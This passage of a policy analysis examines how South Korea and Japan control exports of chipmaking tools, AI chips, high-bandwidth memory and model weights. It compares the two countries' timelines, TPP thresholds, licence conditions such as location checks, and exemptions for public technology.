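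It is hard to say how much the authorisations influenced Seoul in 2023. A government might adopt matching controls to earn a favour from Washington, or keep quiet once it has the favour. The second seems closer to what happened. MOTIR proposed its broad tool controls about six months after SK hynix lost its status. That timing fits the idea that Seoul then needed to offer something, but doesn't prove it.

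South Korea also sold a great deal to China. About 72 per cent of its memory chip exports went to China and Hong Kong in 2022, according to *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, by Kim and Cho of a South Korean institute for industrial economics. They used detailed customs data and a gravity equation, a standard model of trade between countries, to look for changes after the American controls of 2020, October 2022 and October 2023.

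Only the October 2022 round had a statistically significant link with lower Korean chip exports to China. Kim and Cho put the overall fall at 14 per cent and the fall in memory at 32 per cent. Unit prices for memory fell too. The American controls may not explain all of this, because the world memory market was in a deep slump, which would also be expected to lower prices. But the cause mattered less to officials in early 2023 than the fall in sales to their largest customer, and they had little reason to risk Chinese retaliation as well.

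Finally, the United States needed South Korea less than it needed Japan. No Korean company makes advanced lithography scanners, and South Korea was not part of the January 2023 understanding between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Korean companies were mainly buyers of the tools that those three governments wanted to restrict.

### The 21 items of December 2024

South Korea's first update to its control list after the law changed began on December 6, 2024, when MOTIE published a draft adding 21 items, including quantum computers, very low temperature cooling systems and 3D printing equipment. MOTIE said many countries already had similar controls, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers*. METI had given much the same reason for its tool controls in 2023.

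MOTIE allowed 20 days for comments and expected the rule to take effect in the first half of 2025. It published the final notice on February 28, 2025 and put it into force the same day, according to *Republic of Korea* by Global Trade Alert, a trade policy monitor. The whole procedure took 84 days, 64 of them after the comment period. Global Trade Alert counts 53 affected products in 16 sectors, so a short list of control entries can cover a fairly wide range of goods.

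Japan usually gives exporters about two months between the final text and the first day they need a licence, but South Korea gave them none in this round. Companies could prepare from the draft, but they could not be sure of the final wording. The lack of notice probably contributes to the accidental violations that Yoon & Yang describe.

On the same day as the draft, MOTIE officials met Korean toolmakers in Seoul, four days after the United States announced new controls on chipmaking tools. The companies asked for a more active government role, larger tax credits and quick passage of a law to support the chip industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'US Export Control Emergency' Semiconductor Equipment Industry, "Government Please Take Active Role"*. The draft can hardly have been a response to the American announcement, since officials could not have prepared 21 technical entries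 in four days.

### When did the first chip and tool entries appear?

By July 2026 the Korean list had entries 3A901 to 3A903 for chips and 3B901 to 3B904 for chipmaking equipment. One of them covered AI chips. When the ministry created these entries is uncertain, and the date matters because they are the earliest sign of Korean chip controls outside the established groups.

South Korea probably could not have followed the 2023 controls before August 2024, when the change in its law took effect. The 21 items of February 2025 are most likely where it did so, because they came soon afterwards and MOTIE justified them by pointing to other countries' controls. The AI chip entry also used the same data transfer rate, 600 gigabytes per second, as an entry that Japan introduced in spring 2025. South Korea's trade security agency described the Japanese entry in a report covered by The Asia Business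 Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*. The shared figure suggests that the two governments worked from a common text.

The Chambers sanctions guide is evidence for a later date, because it identified no unilateral controls as of August 2025. If "unilateral" there means any control outside the four groups, the entries must date from between August 2025 and July 2026. If it excludes controls coordinated with other countries, February 2025 remains possible. February 2025 seems more likely, but a firm chronology of Korean chip controls would require the text of that notice.

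Even if the first of these entries dates from February 2025, it came 19 months after Japan's tool controls took effect. South Korean commentary in 2025 still treated tool controls mainly as something other countries did. The trade security agency's report reviewed the Japanese and Dutch lists and noted that the Netherlands was adopting specifications similar to the American ones. An economist quoted in the same article saw no damage to the Korean chip industry and thought the industry should strengthen its place in the supply chain.

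### The tools in the July 2026 draft

MOTIR discussed chip controls with industry 76 days before it published the 2026 draft. On April 28 it held its first "trade security dialogue" with ten companies and associations from the chip, AI and quantum industries. Officials briefed them on American chip control bills and new Chinese supply chain rules. They also went through proposals on chips, AI and quantum technology under discussion in the international export control groups, according to 안 (2026), in *美·中 반도체 수출통제…정부, 기업과 첫 무역안보 대화*.

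The draft reorganises the equipment entries as 3B501 to 3B504 and adds new tools. The table compares Japan's 2023 list with the additions that BKL single out.

| Process step | Japan's 2023 list | New in South Korea's 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Machines for films of cobalt, tungsten, ruthenium, silicon or insulating material, and for the reflective layers of EUV masks | Machines for cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium; for insulating films in gaps under 25 nanometres wide; for growing silicon or silicon-germanium crystal; for atomic layer deposition; and two kinds that carry out several steps under one roof or in one chamber |
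| Lithography | Immersion scanners; machines that coat and develop wafers for EUV; protective covers for EUV masks and machines for making them | Scanners that the existing entry misses; protective covers for EUV masks |
| Etching | 3 items | None singled out |
| Cleaning | 3 items | None singled out |
| Annealing | 1 item | None singled out |
| Inspection | 1 item | None singled out |

Atomic layer deposition builds a film one layer of atoms at a time by letting in different gases in turn. It can coat the walls of a deep, narrow hole evenly, which makes it useful for memory chips and the newest transistors. The full entry presumably has numerical limits, since chipmakers also use such machines for less advanced products.

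The Korean list closely matches Japan's on deposition. Both cover cobalt plating, cobalt and tungsten filling, and ruthenium deposition, and both use a width of 25 nanometres in the entry for filling gaps without leaving holes. The Korean ministry seems to have copied these specifications from a shared list rather than working them out from scratch.

The new lithography entry covers machines that the existing entry, 3B001.f.1, does not. If 3B001.f.1 follows the Wassenaar formula, which does not cover immersion scanners, the new entry probably would. South Korea makes no such scanners, but its chipmakers own many and sell old equipment when they modernise a plant. A licence requirement would therefore matter mostly for used machines, which are worth controlling because China wants older lithography machines.

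EUV pellicles are very thin membranes that keep dust off the mask, the plate that carries the circuit pattern. Light passes through the pellicle on every exposure and wears it out, so chipmakers need a steady supply. A government can use a licence on a consumable like this to pressure a plant that already has its machines, but it can't do so with a scanner delivered years ago.

South Korea's list may be narrower than Japan's in etching, cleaning, annealing and inspection. The additions alone can't establish this, because the older entries, 3B901 to 3B904, could already cover some of those machines. American officials would have to make the full comparison if the MATCH bill became law and required "equivalent" controls.

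The draft also catches up with more recent Japanese changes. It adds electronic modules containing reprogrammable logic chips, which Japan has controlled since February 2026. Outside the chip industry, it adds peptide synthesisers, single-use centrifuges, equipment related to suborbital vehicles, and catalyst-filled columns for separating hydrogen isotopes.

### Did the 2026 changes take effect?

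MOTIR said it expected the amended notice to take effect on September 1, 2026. Comments closed on August 12, so officials had 20 days to read them, settle the text and publish it. There is no firm confirmation that they met the September 1 date. Yoon & Yang, writing three days after that date, warn exporters in general terms about newly designated items but don't mention this amendment. Because the 50 days is only the planned time, the 84 days taken in the previous round is a safer guide to how fast the ministry acts.

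The comment period was ten days longer than in December 2024, so MOTIR planned to save time only after it closed, by cutting the period that followed from 64 days to 20. Twenty days would be tight for a draft with so many technical entries, particularly if chipmakers and toolmakers sent detailed objections.

### How South Korea compares with Japan

| Round | Draft | In force | Draft to force |
|---|---|---|---|
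| South Korea, 21 items | December 6, 2024 | February 28, 2025 | 84 days |
| South Korea, chips and tools | July 13, 2026 | September 1, 2026 (planned) | 50 days (planned) |
| Japan, four list rounds from 2023 to 2026 | | | 114 to 163 days |

South Korea is faster mostly because it gives exporters little or no time between the final text and the date the rules take effect. Japan gets from the draft to the final text about as quickly, so the two countries would be about equally fast if METI dropped its wait after the final text. The difference reflects how each ministry treats exporters more than it reflects the two statutes.

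South Korea made no clear public commitment to control these tools, so the time it took to reach the draft has no obvious starting date. The National Assembly voted in January 2024 to give the ministry a suitable power, about two and a half years before the broad tool draft. The technology deal of October 2025 came about eight and a half months before the draft, but it was too general to be a good starting point.

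Comparing the dates on which both countries began to control similar items gives a clearer picture:

| Item | In force in Japan | In force in South Korea | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced deposition tools and EUV pellicles | July 23, 2023 | September 1, 2026 (planned) | South Korea 1,136 days later |
| Quantum computers | September 8, 2024 | February 28, 2025 | South Korea 173 days later |
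| 3D printing and very low temperature cooling equipment | May 28, 2025 | February 28, 2025 | South Korea 89 days earlier |
| Modules with reprogrammable chips | February 14, 2026 | September 1, 2026 (planned) | South Korea 199 days later |

These matches are approximate because the technical limits may differ between the two countries. The three-year delay for chipmaking tools still stands out, because South Korea followed within about half a year on quantum computers and acted before Japan on 3D printing and cooling equipment. Its chipmakers have much less at stake in those products than in their Chinese plants. The change in the law must also have helped, since the 2023 tools are the only items in the table that Japan controlled before August 2024.

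How fast South Korea could carry out an AI agreement would therefore depend heavily on what the agreement restricted. MOTIR could probably copy a partner's finished specification into the notice in two or three months. But if the agreement hurt SK hynix or Samsung, MOTIR might not draft a rule for years.

### The Russia lists

South Korea's controls on exports to Russia show how quickly the ministry acts under pressure. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and from March 26 Korean companies needed separate approval to send 57 kinds of unlisted goods and technology to Russia or Belarus. The government announced this requirement the day before it took effect and expanded its help desk for exporters, according to Kim's *Export Controls on '57 Non-Strategic Items' to Russia and Belarus*. The controls took effect 30 days after the invasion and eight days after Japan's main export bans.

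The large expansion took much longer, coming 14 months into the war. MOTIE added 741 items on April 24, 2023, bringing the total to 798, and the new rules took effect four days later. Officials would refuse most exports of these goods but could still approve some, such as those already under contract or going to wholly owned subsidiaries. The Asia Business Daily lists memory chips, machine tools, bearings, stainless steel products and cars costing more than $50,000 among the additions.

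That last example helps explain how the ministry could add so many items at once. Any exporter can tell whether a car costs more than $50,000, but an entry for deposition machines has to separate advanced tools from ordinary ones, and engineers may argue for months about where to draw the line. South Korea also sold far less to Russia than to China, so it could bear the sales lost to a broad ban.

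The ministry kept adding items, and Yoon & Yang put the total at 1,402 by September 2026. But the original 57 items plus the additions announced in 2023 and 2024 come to 1,723, so the ministry must have merged or removed some entries, or counted overlapping ones twice. Growth in the number of items is therefore only a rough measure of how much trade the controls affect.

Some changes loosened the controls. The notice drafted in December 2024 let companies send medical devices to Russia for humanitarian purposes without a licence if they first filed a form showing that the goods qualified. A ministry can use the same instrument to correct a rule that turns out too broad, although here the correction came well after the broad lists.

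South Korea could presumably use this method to stop unlisted chips or servers from reaching a few named countries. It would work less well for an AI agreement meant to let most trade with China continue. The rules on Russia save time by restricting whole categories, but an agreement on China would probably need technical distinctions that take longer to draw.

### How long licences take in practice

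A control can take effect quickly but still cause long delays if officials need months to decide on each application. In September 2026, *Çip ihracatında izin krizi* (Oral, 2026) reported that some Korean licences for chipmaking equipment were taking more than two months instead of a few days. It also reported that companies were redesigning products to get around the restrictions, which raised costs by up to 20 per cent.

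These figures describe the bad cases, since only "some" licences took that long and 20 per cent is an upper limit. MOTIR's average processing times and number of pending applications would be better measures. But two months is long by the ministry's earlier standards. In 2023 it normally reviewed an individual licence for a strategic item in 15 days, and it cut this to five days for Japan when it restored Japan's trusted status.

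The July 2026 draft can't have caused the two-month delays directly. Oral's article appeared on September 15, two weeks after the new entries could first have applied, so any licence that had already taken more than two months must have begun under the older rules. If MOTIR has since added many more deposition tools to the list, the queue may well have grown.

The delays may occur because officials have too few engineers who can judge whether a machine is suitable for advanced chips. Officials may also be checking Chinese buyers more carefully, or holding applications while they consult other agencies or the United States. More staff would help with a shortage of engineers, but would do little to shorten a deliberate delay.

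The redesigns are harder to judge. The control has worked if a company removes a capability that only advanced chips need, because the buyer gets a less useful machine, but the buyer may lose very little if the company only changes a specification enough to keep the machine off the list. A toolmaker would find a 20 per cent increase in cost worth paying if it would otherwise lose a Chinese order to a local competitor during a two-month wait.

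안 reports that MOTIR had planned to set up a trade security hotline with industry associations in the first half of 2026. Officials could use a hotline to learn sooner when an entry is unclear or an application is stuck, but it wouldn't make the decision easier. A partner government that wanted strict controls also might not see every delay as a fault.

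## Can these laws reach AI chips, and what could they require of them?

METI and MOTIR already have AI chips on their control lists, so neither country would need a new statute for the second test obligation, licensing chips above a performance threshold. The third obligation, verifying where exported chips are and who uses them, is harder. Both ministries can make an exporter collect promises from its customers and send in reports, but neither has authority over the owner of the foreign data centre where the chips end up.

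### Japan's two entries

Since May 28, 2025, companies have needed a licence to export the most powerful AI chips from Japan. METI created this requirement by adding two entries to the ministerial ordinance. Article 6, item 1 covers the chips, and Article 7, item 7 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one of them. Neither entry needed a Cabinet Order, according to METI's table of that year's changes.

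The second entry matters a lot because most buyers want complete servers, often with eight AI processors each, and a server needs a licence if it contains even one listed chip.

According to METI's explanatory slides, a chip originally needed a licence only if it met both of these limits:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000
- a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second between the chip and other chips, counting both directions but leaving out volatile memory (the working memory beside the processor)

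The transfer rate affects how well chips work together. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave chips idle.

A product's name makes no difference. METI's circular includes graphics processors, tensor processors, neural processors, reprogrammable chips and chips designed for one customer's purpose.

METI needed a new measure because the older entry for computers counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long. That precision suits scientific simulations, but AI chips do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a chip could be excellent for AI and still score poorly on the old measure.

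### How to calculate TPP

METI's current formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Neural networks consist mostly of such steps. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately. An exporter can therefore take the number of operations from the data sheet and multiply it by the bit length of the longest input to the multiplication.

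If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest score. A chip scores 6,000 if it performs 375 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 750 trillion at 8 bits.

In its slides on the current definition, METI mistakenly put the 16-bit case in this example at 2 × 150 MacTOPS, which gives only 4,800. It later corrected the 150 to 187.5 in a separate notice. The American rules have a threshold of 4,800 and use 150 in their own example, so METI's officials probably adapted the American text and forgot to change this number.

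The calculations below apply the two limits to three Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's published specifications for the versions that go into large servers. The transfer rates combine the speeds of NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between processors, and the chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server.

| Chip | Operations per second at 16 bits | TPP | Transfer rate | Licence under both limits? | Licence under TPP alone? |
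|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 900 + 128 = 1,028 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 trillion | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 400 + 128 = 528 GB/s | No | Yes |
| A100 | 312 trillion | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 + 64 = 664 GB/s | No | No |

Removing the transfer limit changes the status of only the H800. Nvidia made this chip for China after the United States adopted a similar pair of limits in October 2022, slowing the chip's connections without slowing its AI calculations. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its own technical report, so good engineers could evidently work around the slower connections.

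The A100 stays below 6,000 only because exporters must use its speed on ordinary, dense calculations. Nvidia also advertises the chip at 624 trillion operations per second for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. That figure would give a TPP of 9,984.

The 2025 definition was more ambiguous. It used the bit length of the longest input or output, and AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits. Counting 32 bits would also have put the A100 at 9,984. METI's own worked example at the time counted a 16-bit operation as 16 bits, and the current formula removes the ambiguity by ignoring outputs.

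### From two limits to one

The United States dropped its transfer limit in October 2023 because of chips like the H800. Japan nevertheless put one in its 2025 entry, and South Korea's entry for AI chips, 3A903, also had one.

Japan seems to have removed the limit on February 14, 2026. The new wording covers any chip with at least one digital processor unit and a TPP of at least 6,000. METI also removed the reference to transfer rates from the accompanying definition.

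METI described the new entry as a revision of the wording, while CISTEC called it a relaxation and attributed it to an agreement among allies outside Wassenaar. CISTEC is partly right, because the 2025 entry also covered analogue chips and some unusual designs, including ones that calculate with light, while the new entry lists only digital processors. But removing the transfer limit tightens control of chips like the H800, which for now matter far more commercially than chips that calculate with light. If analogue AI chips become competitive, METI may have to restore them to the entry.

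MOTIR's July 2026 draft, which may since have taken effect, makes the same change. It replaces 3A903 with a new entry, 3A501.a.16, with the TPP limit of 6,000 and no transfer limit. A separate entry, 4A507, would cover computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain such chips. BKL warns companies that it will be harder to keep a product off the list by limiting its connections, and advises them to reassess products they had treated as uncontrolled.

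The limit of 6,000 TPP applies to each chip, so it doesn't cover a server made of weaker chips, however high their combined TPP. A server with eight A100s has a combined TPP of 39,936, about two and a half times that of a single H100, but only the H100 needs a licence as an AI chip. The server might still need a licence under the older entry for computers, which has a limit of 70 weighted teraflops, because the A100 is fairly fast at 64-bit calculations. That would depend partly on whether the server's processors can share memory directly.

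Both governments could close most of this gap without new legislation. If an AI agreement set the threshold at the American level of 4,800, METI would have to change a number in the ordinance, and MOTIR would have to change one in the public notice. The A100 would then need a licence in both countries.

Lowering the TPP threshold much further would be more controversial. TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, and ordinary gaming graphics cards can do a lot. Officials would have to process many more applications for products that contribute little to the largest AI systems, and exporters could reasonably question whether the control was still the "minimum necessary" that Japan's Foreign Exchange Act allows.

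### American chips in Japan and South Korea

Most of the chips above these thresholds are American designs, so two governments regulate their export from Japan or South Korea. For example, a company in Osaka that wants to sell used H100 servers to a buyer in Shenzhen needs a licence from METI because it is exporting a listed item from Japan. It also needs one from the US Commerce Department, because American export rules still apply to these chips abroad, even if a foreign factory made them.

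The Japanese and American thresholds differ, so a company could sell A100s without a METI licence for listed chips but would still need an American licence. For such chips, American enforcement matters more than METI's border controls.

American policy has also changed since Japan wrote its first entry. In January 2026, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, began to review applications case by case for certain chips with a TPP below 21,000 going to China and Macau. The H100 and H800 are both below that figure. As the official notice in the Federal Register (2026) sets out, the exporter must certify several things:

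- The United States has enough supply of the product.
- Making it for China will not use up foundry capacity that American customers need for similar or better chips.
- The recipient has shown that its security procedures are good enough.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product's performance.

An American manufacturer could certify these things much more easily than a dealer in Seoul with a room full of second-hand servers.

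Japan and South Korea can follow a change like this without amending their control lists, by granting licences more or less readily. An agreement on AI chips would therefore have to cover how the ministries decide licence applications as well as the threshold.

### Could a licence require location checks?

Japan's export control law can probably reach AI chips. METI already has a bulk licence for machine tools that carry relocation detectors. Japanese manufacturers typically design these detectors to lock the machine if someone moves it, and only the manufacturer can unlock it.

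METI introduced that arrangement as a relaxation. Exporters accepted the device in return for an easier licence to certain countries. METI could offer AI chip exporters the same bargain, with a bulk licence for chips that can report their location and separate applications for all others. This would also be easier to defend as the minimum necessary than a blanket requirement, because companies could choose between the two options.

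AI chips are harder to track than machine tools. A machine tool can weigh several tonnes, while a few people with a van can move a rack of servers overnight. One possible method uses the time that a chip takes to answer a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a trusted server that gets a reply within a given time can work out the chip's greatest possible distance:

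greatest distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in Seoul within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it could still be in Beijing, which is about 950 kilometres from Seoul. A response within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. The condition would therefore have to specify a strict time limit and a trusted server near each data centre.

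The chip would also have to sign its reply with a secret key that the owner can't copy. Otherwise the owner could leave a small device in Seoul to answer in the chip's place. METI can require an exporter to sell only chips with this feature, but it can't make Nvidia build it, so the condition would amount to a ban if no such chips were available.

Physical inspections need no special hardware. They also don't have to cover every chip, provided that the inspectors choose at random and the owner can't predict the choice. If 5 per cent of the chips in a very large data centre have disappeared, a random check of 60 will find at least one missing about 95 per cent of the time:

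1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.95

The exporter would have to get permission for such visits in the sales contract.

South Korea could also use licence conditions, but it has no well-known counterpart to the relocation detector, so MOTIR would start with less experience.

### End-user reports and consent to resale

METI has more experience with paperwork than with location checks. Its bulk licence conditions for pressure gauges and bellows valves, which chip plants use, already include most of what an AI agreement might ask for. An exporter must notify METI before using this licence for certain destinations. The exporter must also get a written pledge from the end user before shipping, report its exports twice a year, and reply promptly if METI asks for more information.

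The exporter also cannot make "stock sales", in which it ships goods to a warehouse abroad before it has a final customer. This rule would be particularly useful for AI chips, because once a distributor holds thousands of them in stock, the original exporter may not know where they are going.

However, the twice-yearly reports cover what the company exported, not whether the goods are still where it sent them. For AI chips, METI would have to ask for other information, such as how many of the delivered chips the customer still has and at which address. Nothing in the Act appears to prevent that, but a report that relies on the customer's word is weak evidence if the customer is diverting the chips.

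One of the bulk licences has a stronger condition. CISTEC explains that, for most destinations, this licence lapses if the exported item will be put to military use. If the exporter only suspects this, it must notify METI. METI could write a similar condition for chips, under which a licence would lapse if a customer moved them to another country or refused an inspection. The exporter would then have to stop further shipments without waiting for officials to decide.

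South Korea's proposed Article 18-3 would make an exporter suspend sales to a customer it has come to doubt. This could be quite effective against a data centre that is still growing, because the owner will want more chips, but it would be much less so against a buyer that already has all the chips it needs.

The article requires the exporter to consult MOTIR before agreeing to a resale, but a customer that plans to smuggle the chips will not ask for the exporter's consent. MOTIR could partly fix this through a licence condition requiring every sales contract to forbid resale without that consent. An honest customer would then have to ask, and the exporter would have to consult MOTIR. If a customer resold the chips secretly, the exporter could sue for breach of contract, though probably after the chips had gone.

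These tools are better at identifying who owns a chip than who uses it. A data centre in Malaysia can rent all its chips to a company in another country without moving them. Whether this remote access can itself require a licence is a separate legal question, but South Korean officials have already classified some cloud services and online software as strategic items, according to 김 (2026), in *"해외서 AI 접속만 해도 수출통제?"…국내 기업 대응 고심*.

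### Chips that have already left

A new entry applies to exports from the day it takes effect. If a Korean company shipped H800s abroad before South Korea dropped the transfer limit, it did so without a licence for listed chips, so MOTIR has no licence conditions to enforce. The duties in Article 18-3 would not obviously apply either, because the chips were not strategic items when they left.

Japan has the same problem with chips that left before May 2025 (February 2026 for the H800). Licensed chips are not much easier to control, because the buyer can normally send them on to a third country without a second Japanese licence, and any new conditions from METI would bind only the exporter.

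Both ministries still have some leverage over a buyer that wants more chips or complete replacement servers. A company that has everything it needs can ignore the ministries until its hardware wears out or becomes obsolete. AI chips usually stay useful for several years, which is long enough to train multiple generations of models.

The American rules suit this problem better because they require a licence for the re-export itself. Japan or South Korea could copy that approach for their own products, but applying it to Nvidia chips would add little because the United States already claims jurisdiction over those. An AI agreement would probably gain more by having both countries share their export records with the United States. American investigators could then compare what a data centre bought from all three countries with what it still has.

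### High-bandwidth memory

Neither country appears to list high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors need. Neither METI's explanations of the 2025 and 2026 changes nor BKL's summary of the Korean draft mentions it. The evidence is a little weaker for South Korea because BKL describes only the most important changes, but a Seoul law firm would probably have mentioned a control on one of the country's most valuable exports.

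The AI chip entries don't cover this memory indirectly either. An ordinary memory stack stores data and does no arithmetic, so its TPP is zero. A finished AI processor with memory attached needs a licence because of the processor, but exporters can ship the same memory separately without a licence unless the catch-all control applies.

This omission matters because TPP can underrate chips with a lot of fast memory. Nvidia's H20, another chip it designed for China, has a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, but it can move about 4 terabytes per second to and from its memory, more than the H100. An AI model answering questions often spends more time waiting for data than calculating, so the H20 is much more useful for that work than its TPP suggests. A control on memory would make such chips harder for other companies to build.

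Japan does control some of the machines for making the memory. Manufacturers connect the layers of a stack by etching narrow vertical holes through the silicon and filling them with metal. The 2025 ordinance covers etching machines for this purpose if they meet three conditions:

- They cut more than 7 micrometres of silicon per minute.
- They keep the depth even to within 2 per cent across the wafer.
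- They can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

A Chinese memory company would therefore have trouble buying the best Japanese machines for this step, although it could buy the finished memory without a Japanese or Korean licence.

The United States fills this gap. It has controlled high-bandwidth memory since December 2024, and its Foreign Direct Product Rule extends the control to stacks that Samsung and SK hynix make in South Korea. Exporters need a licence if a stack's data rate divided by its area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack, with a data rate of about 819 gigabytes per second and a package area of roughly 120 square millimetres, reaches nearly 7. The US government therefore decides whether Korean companies may sell high-bandwidth memory, one of South Korea's main exports, to China.

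South Korea could add its own entry by public notice, using the same formula. It would then have a say in individual licences but could not approve a sale that the United States had refused. The legal basis would be stronger if several supplier states acted together. Japan would be a natural partner because the American company Micron makes memory in Hiroshima. METI could probably add the memory by ordinance alone, since the heading for integrated circuits is very broad and the ordinance already includes three-dimensional circuits.

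### Diverted Nvidia chips and the Korean memory makers

An investigation into Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, gave Korean companies new reason to worry about American export controls in November 2026. US authorities have suspected since 2024 that Megaspeed diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. The case drew much more attention after the press reported contacts between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. Three committee chairs in the US House of Representatives asked for a closed briefing on those contacts and on Nvidia's safeguards against espionage. *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for Korean chipmakers* (Jo, 2026) reported on November 9 that Samsung and SK hynix could face stricter compliance requirements as suppliers of memory for Nvidia's processors, though the US government had not yet announced new restrictions.

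About a week later, new restrictions affected a different part of the Korean industry. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes an interim American rule on remote access to advanced chips that also sharply reduces a fast track for approved packaging companies. Chipmakers had used it to process orders quickly for chip designers in third countries. The US government wanted to stop Chinese companies from placing such orders through shell companies abroad. The change affects Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean firms that package and test chips.

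If Washington does ask more of the memory makers, they will be in an awkward position, because they supply a component and don't choose who gets the finished processor. SK hynix can check that its memory reaches the factory that joins it to Nvidia's chips, but it would need Nvidia's sales records to know whether a server later went from Singapore to China. Korean law doesn't specifically require it to ask for those records. Article 18-3 would apply only to exporters of strategic items, and high-bandwidth memory doesn't appear to be one.

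## Can these laws reach AI models, software and remote computing?

Both laws cover software and technical information as well as goods, and Japan's METI has added chip-design programs to its list by ministerial ordinance. Neither country appears to list model weights, though each could probably do so without a new statute. Such a control would not cover weights that a developer has published. Renting computing power to foreigners is harder to regulate under these laws, because the customer may never receive a controlled item.

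### Software on the Japanese list

In spring 2025 METI listed three kinds of program for designing and making advanced chips:

- programs for designing advanced packages, in which several chips sit side by side or on top of one another and work as one
- programs for multiple patterning, which split a dense circuit layout across several masks because a single exposure can't print lines so close together
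- computational lithography programs, which predict how light will distort a pattern and alter the mask to compensate

METI's table of that year's changes lists no Cabinet Order for any of the three. The Foreign Exchange Order already had a heading for technology for designing and making integrated circuits, and METI counts programs as technology, so the ministry only had to write the specifications and some definitions in a circular. The entries took effect on May 28, 2025, the same day as those for AI chips.

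METI had used the same heading a year earlier for programs that turn electron microscope images of a chip into a drawing of its circuits, which helps people copy the chip. In that round METI also listed the know-how for making the newest type of transistor, including "process recipes", the settings for each manufacturing step. It left out the design kits that chip factories give their customers.

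These entries describe what a program does, so some may already cover AI. For example, engineers use neural networks to correct masks, and a network trained for that job, including its weights, might need a licence as a computational lithography program. A general-purpose model would not need one, even if an engineer could use it to write such a program.

Software controls are much harder to enforce than hardware controls because downloads don't pass through customs. METI has to rely on the company's records, reports and inspections after the event.

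### Emails, meetings and foreign staff

Under Japanese law, whether a company needs a licence to share controlled technology depends mostly on where the recipient lives. A foreigner normally counts as a resident after six months in Japan, or at once if they work for an office there. Until 2022 a company could therefore give controlled technology to most of its foreign staff without a licence.

Since May 1, 2022, METI has treated some residents as non-residents because a foreign government or organisation strongly influences them. They may have an employment contract with such a government or organisation, receive large payments from a foreign government, or act on its instructions. The category covers only individuals, according to METI's *「みなし輸出」管理の明確化に関する Q&A* (2021). Employers didn't have to collect pledges from existing employees, including those who joined in April 2022, when most Japanese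 companies take on graduates.

South Korea's rule depends on nationality instead. Its decree covers transfers by telephone, fax, email, paper or disk, as well as in-person teaching or demonstration.

If Japan and South Korea both added the weights of a powerful model to their export control lists, a developer in Tokyo could usually let a Canadian engineer who lived there work with the weights without a licence, but a developer in Seoul might need a licence for the same engineer. The Seoul developer would also have to base its internal access controls on nationality.

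### Are model weights a program or a technology?

The Wassenaar lists define a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out, or that someone can convert into that form, and technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A model's weights are numbers, so on their own they look more like information. But developers usually ship them with a short program that reads them, and the package looks like software.

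In January 2025, the United States classified AI model weights as technology rather than software, giving them the control number 4E091. In American control numbers, E stands for technology and D for software.

Japan's export control law is hard to apply to language models because Article 25(1), which METI quotes in slides on cloud services, covers technology for designing, making or using particular kinds of goods. Unlike a lithography program, which is clearly for making chips, a language model isn't for making any particular kind of good.

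The best argument for covering model weights is probably that they are technology for using a computer. Since 2025, METI has listed computers that contain powerful AI chips, and the largest models run on such machines, so an ordinance might be enough to cover the weights. The objection is that "use" normally means running, installing and repairing the equipment, and if METI stretched the word to include weights, almost any program would count. Having the Cabinet add a new heading would be safer than relying on an ordinance alone, though the heading would also have to fit the wording of the Act.

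This question poses little difficulty for South Korea. The Foreign Trade Act's definition of trade includes intangible goods in electronic form, which fits a file of model weights well, and MOTIR writes its own headings. Its problem is that a listing must follow an export control group or comparable multilateral cooperation. The United States has now deleted its own entry for weights, so MOTIR would find it hard to name a partner with a matching control.

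METI's summaries of its list changes from 2024 to early 2026 don't mention model weights, and neither does BKL's account of the Korean draft of July 2026. METI's summaries are stronger evidence because their tables list the changes item by item, while BKL picked out the most important ones.

Either ministry could copy the old American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

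training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, the pieces of words that it learns from. An exporter can work out a chip's TPP from the data sheet, but nobody can tell from a file of weights how long the training lasted. Officials would need the developer's training records, or would have to trust what the developer told them.

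### The exemption for public technology

Japan exempts technology that is already open to an unlimited number of people, for example in books, published patents or files on the internet. It also exempts programs with public source code and transactions whose purpose is to make technology public, such as sending a paper to a journal.

A Japanese developer could therefore post the weights of a listed model online for anyone to download, and would probably need no licence for the first release or for any later copy. But it would need a licence to send the same weights, unpublished, to one customer in Singapore.

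South Korea's exemption covers only technology that is already public. It clearly applies to someone who passes on weights that others have published, but less clearly to the first release, because the weights are still secret when the developer uploads them. MOTIR could use that ambiguity to control a release, but it would be a weak basis for prosecuting anyone, and a clear rule would be better.

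The American rule of January 2025 had the same limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models. All three governments assumed that export controls protect secrets, which excludes published models.

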